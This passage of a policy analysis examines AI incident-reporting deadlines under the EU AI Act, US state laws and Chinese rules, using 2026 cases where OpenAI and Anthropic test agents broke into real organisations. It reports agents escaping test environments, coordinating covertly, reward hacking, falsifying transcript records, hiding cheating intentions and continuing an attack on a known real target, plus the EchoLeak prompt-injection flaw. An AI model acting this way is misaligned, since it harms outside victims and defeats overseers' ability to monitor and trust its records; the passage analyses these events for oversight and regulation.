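The reporting duty may not apply to some of these incidents. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. The agents attacked Hugging Face and the three other organisations during tests, and one of the models in the Hugging Face case was unreleased. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. Hardwareluxx reports that other experts also think the Act does not apply to the incidents.

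The simplest reply is that a released model was involved. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. On this view, the exemption ended for that model when OpenAI released it, even if the company kept testing it.

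OpenAI has two possible answers, neither of them strong. According to TNW, it has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. But the Act covers incidents that a model causes indirectly, so a smaller contribution by GPT-5.6 Sol could be enough. OpenAI could also argue that the tested version was not the released product, because the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk activity. But the Code treats both as versions of the same model.

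The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol would also explain why Bastians and Herbosch consider this attack reportable but doubt that future ones will be. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, and that model had done the same damage, the attack would have had no link to a product on the market. The AI Office's right to a report would then have depended on which models OpenAI chose for the test.

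The Commission has suggested another reason the exemption might not apply. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This is more convincing when a company's engineers rely on an unreleased model every day to run a public service, because the company is already using it much like a finished product. Testing what a model can do before its release is closer to what the exemption seems designed to protect.

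Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". A company with five days to report can't wait for the Commission to decide whether its test counted as placing a model on the market. In practice, the company should report as a precaution, but if it relies on the exemption, it has no clear legal duty to report.

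A Commission official also made the broader argument to Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts to operate in the real world.

The Act gives this argument some support, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is no longer in a simulation. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. The escape does not fit that definition well, since nobody planned it and breaking into Hugging Face was not the system's purpose. The Act's aim of preventing harm supports the official's interpretation better than the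 Act's wording does.

There is little practical reason to exempt escapes from reporting, because a laboratory could still run as many contained tests as it liked and would have to report only when a test caused serious harm outside. Lagodinsky said the Act would need to be updated if the exemption covered such cases. In his view, the risk arises when the technology exists rather than when a company offers it to the public.

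The Code partly fills the gap for signatories. Its incident commitments also apply before release, as act legal notes, so a signatory that did not report an escape from a test would break them. But if the exemption removed the duty in Article 55, the Commission could not penalise the failure to report as an infringement of the Act.

### The Commission's response

In the Commission's first public comment on the quality of incident reports, on 7 September, Regnier said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise and accurate about the measures they planned. He did not mention the Code's deadlines. The AI Office would therefore probably follow up with a company that met the five-day limit but made only a vague promise to improve its safeguards.

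By then the office had started to use its formal powers. It sent its first requests for information in late August, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday. The office may also have sent the requests in more than one batch.

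There were two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press reports mention these companies in connection with the hacking incidents, which makes the investigation of those incidents look larger than it was. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting.

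In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but notes that TNW had not verified it independently. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. In speeches on 9 and 14 October, she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

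The August requests covered the same topics, so Euronews was probably describing those requests and not a new step. Either way, the Euronews report suggests that the AI Office had not got what it needed through informal cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents in July, but the office still had to ask them formally how they contained and tested their models.

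Lawyers disagree about how much more the office can do. According to Mondaq, it can restrict a model's availability in serious cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and can at most impose fines, which appears to be wrong. He is more convincing when he argues that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online. It would achieve even less against an unreleased model that had escaped from a test, because the company was not offering that model to anyone.

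By mid-October, the Commission had not found an infringement of the Act or imposed a penalty over the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. No formal proceedings appear to have followed by early December, and the AI Office has not said publicly whether any of the companies reported late.

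## Finding the model's role in the time allowed

To explain an incident, an investigator has to establish whether a particular model was involved, what it did and on what inputs, why it did it, and which safeguard should have stopped it. The initial report covers only the model's involvement and the chain of events, and the rest can wait for the root cause analysis. In the two best-documented cases of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each linked their models to the attacks within about a day of starting to investigate. A month later, they could still only partly explain the models' behaviour.

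Companies have no settled method for this work. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the Code's third draft required a root cause analysis without explaining how to conduct one or what information to use. The final Code doesn't prescribe a method either.

Ezell and colleagues propose one based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They sort causes into three groups:

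- **System factors** are fixed features of the product, such as the model's training and its standing instructions from the developer.
- **Contextual factors** are the conditions of the particular case, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

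An incident usually has causes in all three groups, so a company that stops at the first cause it finds may fix the wrong thing.

### Whether the model was involved

A provider that runs its own model can search its logs for anything the victim also recorded, such as times, addresses or stolen passwords. OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face this way. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigating an internal alert found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

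Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had enough evidence alone to establish the model's role. Axios reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell from them which model was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' files but did not at first connect them with the attack.

OpenAI made the connection a day after the alert of 19 July, but it had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the same hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software server, and they took the server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an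 earlier response. These signs could not have started the five-day window, because the attack had not yet happened, but staff who understood them might have recognised the attack sooner or prevented it.

Anthropic had no complaint from a victim to guide its review. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed had led to the three break-ins. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed its break-in.

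This search was quick because Anthropic knew to look for internet traffic from tests that should have had none. Harmful advice from a chatbot leaves no such trace, because a conversation about medicine doses looks much the same whether the user later recovers or dies.

A company can't search data it no longer has. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If a customer's agent had done in April what Anthropic's own test agent did, and nobody had noticed, then under a 30-day limit the conversation would have been deleted about two months before the July review.

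Attackers can also spread their work over many conversations. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. An investigator who read only one of those conversations would have had little reason to suspect that the model was involved in an attack. Someone has to connect the conversations to see the attack, which takes longer if they come from different accounts.

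### What the model did

The investigator next needs a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs. For an agent, Ezell and colleagues include the developer's and user's instructions, any web pages or files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and its tools' responses. They also recommend logging the scaffolding, the software that passes information between the model and its tools. If the scaffolding cuts off an error message, the agent may repeat a mistake because it never received the warning. A log of only the agent's actions would make this look like a fault in the model.

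When the records are complete and fairly short, a company can work out the chain of events in days. Six days after identifying its three breaches, Anthropic published a step-by-step account of each. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Point (3) of the initial report requires this kind of detail.

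The Hugging Face attack was much harder to reconstruct, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

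Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. In its analysis, it left a large amount of data out of an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. METR found no case of it lying, but could not rule it out.

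The records had gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much of the agents' activity on the board was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of it.

Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had replaced the real output of a command with their own text. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read, and neither organisation appears to have said whether they are.

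An agent may be able to alter the record of its own actions, so providers need to keep at least one copy where the agent cannot reach it. Older reporting systems did not have to address this problem, because products such as insulin pumps do not edit their own logs.

### Why the model did it

A transcript shows what came before a harmful action, but not which part led to it. Replaying the incident with one condition changed at a time can show this, but Ezell and colleagues note that replays require the same model version, settings and software environment as the original.

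Because a model's responses vary, a single replay proves little. Suppose Halvorn, the invented provider from the specimen report, replays the hotel case 100 times and its agent guesses a password in 10 of the runs. Halvorn then removes the "login refused" message, and the agent guesses a password in 6 of another 100 runs. Chance could easily explain that difference. If Halvorn ran each version 1,000 times and the agent guessed a password in 100 runs of the first and 60 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand such comparisons.

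Rare behaviour requires even more replays. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will not show it. Halvorn would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It could save time by starting each replay just before the harmful step, but it would learn nothing about how the agent got to that point.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. OpenAI could quickly undo the update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but it could only suggest that several changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", might have caused the flattery together. Testing each change separately could have found no problem with any of them.

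Other causes are easy to find. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. When a company changes one thing and the behaviour starts immediately afterwards, comparing the versions before and after may be enough to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues, who discuss both cases, recommend keeping a log of changes for every version.

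### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned work. The evidence is clearest for the impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

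OpenAI then looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. It used automated reviews of millions of past runs, including the models' written reasoning, and found that the models cheated and probed forbidden systems more often as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software library instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward for a perfect match.

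This makes training a likely cause, but a trend and some examples cannot show how much it contributed. A direct test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it still behaved this way. For a large model, that could take far longer than 60 days.

After the incident, OpenAI also ran an experiment in which it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. It found in preliminary tests that this could reduce the model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. This is stronger evidence than a trend because OpenAI changed the conditions itself. But it changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI's account of the test does not name the model either.

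The model may not have been behind most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model that had powered about 95% of the agents. It told METR that it had encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not access it. METR could not query the model either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented investigators from replaying the incident on it. Even with access, they could not have reproduced the attack by replaying one agent, because each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others.

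### What stated reasoning can prove

Investigators of both companies' incidents relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote while working. This reasoning can be very informative, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions and cheat anyway.

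Conflicting accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face show how uncertain this evidence can be. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) on 29 July, said the agents were looking for answers to their test. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, publishing the same day, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

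METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, and days before the attack, the agents had found a way to generate the answers themselves. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and reject any they had not earned. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

The right fix depends on the agents' motive. If they were trying to get the answers, a company could prevent a repeat by keeping the answers out of reach. But that would not have stopped agents that already had them. If a company confidently gave the wrong motive in its final report, the AI Office could accept the wrong fix.

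Outsiders usually have even less information. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Copilot might have failed to distinguish the instructions from a genuine request, or it might have distinguished them and complied anyway. The public advisories did not contain enough detail to determine which happened.

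Anthropic also relied on stated reasoning in its three cases. It had told its models that they had no internet access, though they did. It concluded that the breaches were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, their tendency to act as their developers intend. It also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had defined which systems were in scope. Replays with corrected instructions could test this.

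The stated reasoning does not entirely excuse the models. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The three models had different tasks, so these results do not establish that newer models behave better, and Anthropic warns against drawing that conclusion without more tests. To compare them fairly, Anthropic would have to give all three the same task many times.

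### Which safeguard failed

A company can often identify a failed safeguard faster than it can explain the model's behaviour, because it can compare the safeguard's actual settings with the intended ones. Within a week, Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. It acknowledged that live monitoring, or a more thorough review of the logs by either company, could have revealed the mistake earlier.

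Investigators can test some safeguards on the recorded transcripts, without running the model. OpenAI did this with a tool that reviews agents' risky actions before they take effect, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company also claims the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

These results are useful, but OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what the attack looked like, so the same tools might miss a different one. They might also flag so many harmless runs that staff begin to ignore the alerts. An alert is only useful if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff investigated an alert from this test and let the test continue.

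OpenAI had switched off the filters to measure the models' full abilities. The filters did not malfunction and nobody got around them, so they do not quite fit the Code's wording on failed and circumvented safeguards. A company should still list them among the other contributing factors, because switching them off helps explain why nothing else stopped the agents.

### How long the work took

The two investigations give a rough measure of how much a large AI company can find out, and how soon.

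| Finding | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's involvement | 20 July, a day after the alert | 24 July, a day after the review began |
| Detailed public account of events | 26 August, 37 days after attribution | 30 July, 6 days after discovery |
| Failed safeguards | Containment work began on 20 July, with a full public account on 26 August | Main cause public on 30 July |
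| Reasons for the models' behaviour | Partial explanation on 26 August | Provisional view on 30 July, with deeper analysis still under way about a month later |

A confidential report would take less time than publication dates suggest, because companies also have to edit, redact and get approval for what they publish. OpenAI probably knew much of the chain of events well before 26 August.

Five days was enough for the initial report in both cases. By 25 July, OpenAI knew which test and which models were involved, had evidence linking them to the victim, and had taken its first corrective measures. Anthropic's own account gives the date of discovery, which press reports had left open, as 24 July. A five-day window starting then would have ended on 29 July, and Anthropic knew at least as much by that date. A notice to the Commission on 30 July, the day of publication, would have been one day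 late.

More days would not have produced a reliable root cause analysis of the Hugging Face attack. By 4 August, fifteen days after OpenAI's attribution, METR had made only one visit and seen about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. At that point, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

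The four-week interval for updates fits this investigation better. An intermediate report on 18 August would have come two days after METR's last visit and could have replaced the early account of the agents' motives with a better-supported one.

Some circumstances made both cases easier to investigate. The incidents happened in the companies' own tests, so the companies had the instructions, the transcripts and usually the model. OpenAI also involved teams from across the company and hired the security firm CrowdStrike. A smaller provider whose model had caused harm inside a customer's product would have to meet the same deadlines with fewer staff and less evidence.

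### Whether the windows are too short

A company usually cannot find the root cause of an incident in two or five days, but the initial report does not have to include it.

The two-day deadline is still hard to meet when someone else has most of the evidence, such as a network operator who is busy restoring power. The provider could then meet it only by submitting a report with little detail. Such a report on day two is probably still more useful to the authorities than a full one on day ten, because they can learn from it which other operators use the same model.

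Early reports may also be wrong. A company that names a cause on day five may become attached to it, or investigators may stop looking for others. The company can avoid this by leaving the cause out of the initial report or labelling it as a guess. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach discusses OpenAI's public statements, which the company later revised to mention limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such revisions are not a failure of reporting as long as the company dates them and makes them openly. The Code's intermediate reports are a natural place for dated corrections.

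The final deadline is harder to defend. A company can switch a model off and declare the incident resolved, which starts the 60 days, before it knows why the model caused harm. If OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face incident as resolved on 25 July, when it stopped using the research model, its final report would have been due on 23 September. That was four weeks after the two investigations appeared, so 60 days would have been enough for everything they contained, but it might not have been enough to establish how the behaviour arose in training.

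The Code's definition of resolution offers some protection, because the company also has to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Switching off one model may not do that if others have learned the same behaviour, and a company that does not know the cause cannot be sure which of its other models share it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained control of an OpenAI server using material that the first agents had left behind. OpenAI later also stopped work on models derived from the main one, and on 29 July it shut down another version that it had initially missed.

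But the protection is limited. A company could assess the risk, conclude that no similar model remains in use, and in good faith declare the incident resolved. Its final report could then leave the cause unexplained, and the Code would set no deadline for reporting what the company found afterwards. The lack of any scheduled report after the 60 days is therefore a bigger problem than the length of that period.

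### Provisional reports and preserved evidence

The AI Office could accept a provisional final report when the cause is still unknown. The company would submit everything it had by day 60, list the explanations it was still testing and give a date for a supplement. A company could offer this voluntarily under the Code's current text. NIS2 already uses progress reports for ongoing incidents. Without a fixed date for each supplement, though, a company could delay completing the report indefinitely.

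Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation requires it, so that evidence isn't lost. They also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. Companies would then store more private conversations, which conflicts with the EU's rules on keeping no more personal data than necessary. A duty to keep logs that began only when a company suspected an incident would be easier to justify, but it would come too late for anything the company had already deleted.

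The duty should also cover the model. OpenAI locked the weights away from researchers, but a company could instead keep one copy on an isolated computer for replays. This carries some risk with a model that has already escaped from one test environment, so the AI Office might reasonably accept a delay while the company builds a safer environment.

### Outside investigators and stated confidence

METR's work shows what outside investigators can add. Its team challenged the common account of the agents' motives, measured how much evidence was missing and published the weaknesses of its own methods. The team also described OpenAI as very forthcoming. After METR noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts.

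The investigators still worked within limits agreed with OpenAI. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credits. It acknowledged that it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders when drafting the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

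Anthropic planned a similar review by METR, with access to all the transcripts and the ability to query the models. That would allow the replays that were impossible at OpenAI. But AI companies can choose whether to invite investigators, unlike airlines after a crash. The AI Office could partly make up for this by using its power to evaluate models, though it would have to act before the company deleted the evidence or restricted access to it.

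A cheaper improvement would be for companies to state how confident they are in each part of their explanation. In its final report, Halvorn might write:

| Claim | Confidence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent guessed the administrator's password | High | Halvorn's log matches the hotel group's server log |
| The "login refused" message made guessing more likely | Moderate | Without the message, guessing fell from 10% to 6% of 1,000 replays, but Halvorn tested only one booking problem |
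| Training taught the model to treat a refused login as an obstacle | Low | Similar behaviour became more common during training, but Halvorn has not trained a model without those rewards |

The AI Office could then judge the proposed fix against the evidence for it. If Halvorn planned only to change the "login refused" message, the office could point out that the agent still guessed passwords in 6% of replays without the message. If Halvorn planned only to change the model's training, the office could ask for a second safeguard until the change was shown to work in a new model.

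## Deadlines for AI incidents in the United States and China, and proposed alternatives

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents that involve the most advanced AI models. California's law is already in force and allows 15 days. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's probably does too. Both allow 72 hours, which is shorter than three of the Code's four deadlines. All three state laws cover far fewer events than the Code. China's rules on generative AI require reports to the authorities about illegal content, but don't specify a number of days.

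| Rules | Trigger | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Optional | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Finding, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Optional | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Having reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Optional | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
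| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content or misuse by a user | No fixed number of days | None set | Relevant authorities |
| The Code | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks, then a final report 60 days after resolution | AI Office, and national authorities as applicable |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

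### One definition in three states

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
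- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit this behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

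New York (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) and Illinois have adopted the same definition. The 24-hour rule does not widen it, so a developer that found its chatbot telling patients to take a dangerous dose of a medicine would have no duty under these laws to warn anyone within 24 hours unless the event already fit one of the four categories.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But those facts must support a belief that the event meets the whole definition, whereas the Code's deadline runs from when a signatory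 knows of its model's involvement. If a company traced an attack to its model on Monday but took a month to find signs that the model had deceived it, its 72-hour deadline in New York could fall weeks after its five-day deadline in the EU.

The state reports are much shorter than the Code's initial report. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Reporting channels in all three states must also include a question on whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

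It is less clear when the Illinois duty to report incidents starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and only certain duties start a year later. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* favours the earlier date, because it sets the 2028 date for safety frameworks and audits but not for incident reports. However, the state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2029, which would fit a 2028 start.

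### How New York kept its deadline and narrowed its definition

New York's first version of the RAISE Act had the same 72-hour deadline but a broader definition. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. These events counted even if they injured no one, as long as they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of a disaster, which the text defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

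New York Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents, like California's. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline instead, but the law was to be rewritten in 2026 largely to match California's language, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the shorter deadline among the law's advantages over California's.

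New York's rewritten law kept the 72-hour deadline and adopted California's definition of an incident. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the first version could have required a report within 72 hours, but the current version requires none. New York would have learned more about such a theft under the old definition, even with a 15-day deadline, than it will under the new one.

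### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

Arnold and Llerena applied the state definition to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and concluded that reporting was arguably not mandatory. Three of the four categories require a kind of harm the attack did not cause. The fourth, deception, applies only if three conditions are all met.

The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against their developer. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception grew somewhat stronger in August, when investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, though OpenAI maintains that the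 falsification did not alter its monitors' logs.

The condition about testing is easier to meet because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the final condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and this attack injured nobody and cost relatively little. A regulator could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that both had just happened. The condition requires increased risk, not 50 casualties. The argument that it was met is stronger than their analysis suggests, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against filing.

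OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July 2026, and the table counts deadlines from that date. Only California's law was in force then, but the table applies the other state laws as if they were also in force.

| Rule | Was the attack reportable? | Report due if so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Arguably not | 4 August |
| New York, current definition | Arguably not | 23 July |
| New York, first definition | Probably | 23 July |
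| Illinois | Arguably not | 23 July |
| China | No, because it involved neither illegal content nor misuse by a user | No fixed date |
| The Code | Yes on the wider reading of the five-day window, uncertain on the narrower one | 25 July |

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, so it could have met every deadline in the table. In this case, whether a government would receive a report depended on the definition of an incident, not the length of the deadline.

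The state laws avoid one of the EU's problems. They apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a sufficiently large model, so OpenAI could not have argued that an unreleased model was exempt. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. California might therefore have learned something about the attack without an incident report. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip or weaken its risk assessments if its duty to report depends on them and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

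### China

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider to remove illegal content promptly, retrain or adjust its model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) require a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other departments.

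"Timely" is roughly as vague as the EU's "without undue delay", and China has no equivalent of the Code that specifies a number of days. The Future of Life Institute describes China's system as reporting on "information-integrity compliance" that is not directly tied to catastrophic events. A provider would have to report banned political content produced by its chatbot, but these AI rules would not clearly require a report if the same model broke into another company's servers during a test. China's general cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines for reporting network incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

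Some companies have gone further voluntarily. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for certain risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

### What a deadline cannot fix

The number of days also changes nothing for other kinds of incident that the definition excludes.

| Event | Three state laws | The Code |
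| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's wrong medical advice kills one person | No report | 10 days |
| The same advice kills 60 people | Probably no report, because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of behaviour | 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known use | No report | 5 days on the wider reading |
| A model secretly disables its developer's monitoring, with no harm | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No window |

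The state laws are broader than the Code only in the last row, where they cover some near misses. In the other rows, a developer that met a 72-hour deadline would tell the authorities less than one that reported late under the Code.

American data-breach law offers some evidence that definitions affect results. Wei and Heim cite research on states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Vague definitions can have a similar effect. When the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

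### The design choices in Wei and Heim's paper

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The deadline is not one of them, but each choice affects how much time reporters should have.

| Choice | Options | What it implies for deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | A regulator can punish a missed deadline, but a system for learning may gain more from a fuller report |
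| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, government bodies and others | A company's deadline can't speed up news that only a victim has |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Different harms may need different response times |
| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to a near miss or actual harm | Near misses can usually wait longer than harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | A strict deadline fits a mandatory system best |
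| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Officials can't easily ask an anonymous reporter for missing facts |
| Action after a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | A fast report is useful only if someone can act on it |

The right-hand column is mostly inference, because Wei and Heim make only one direct recommendation about timing. They suggest that companies could report severe AI incidents shortly after discovery and add details and findings later. The Code already works this way. The state laws require the early report, but they only allow later amendments and do not require them.

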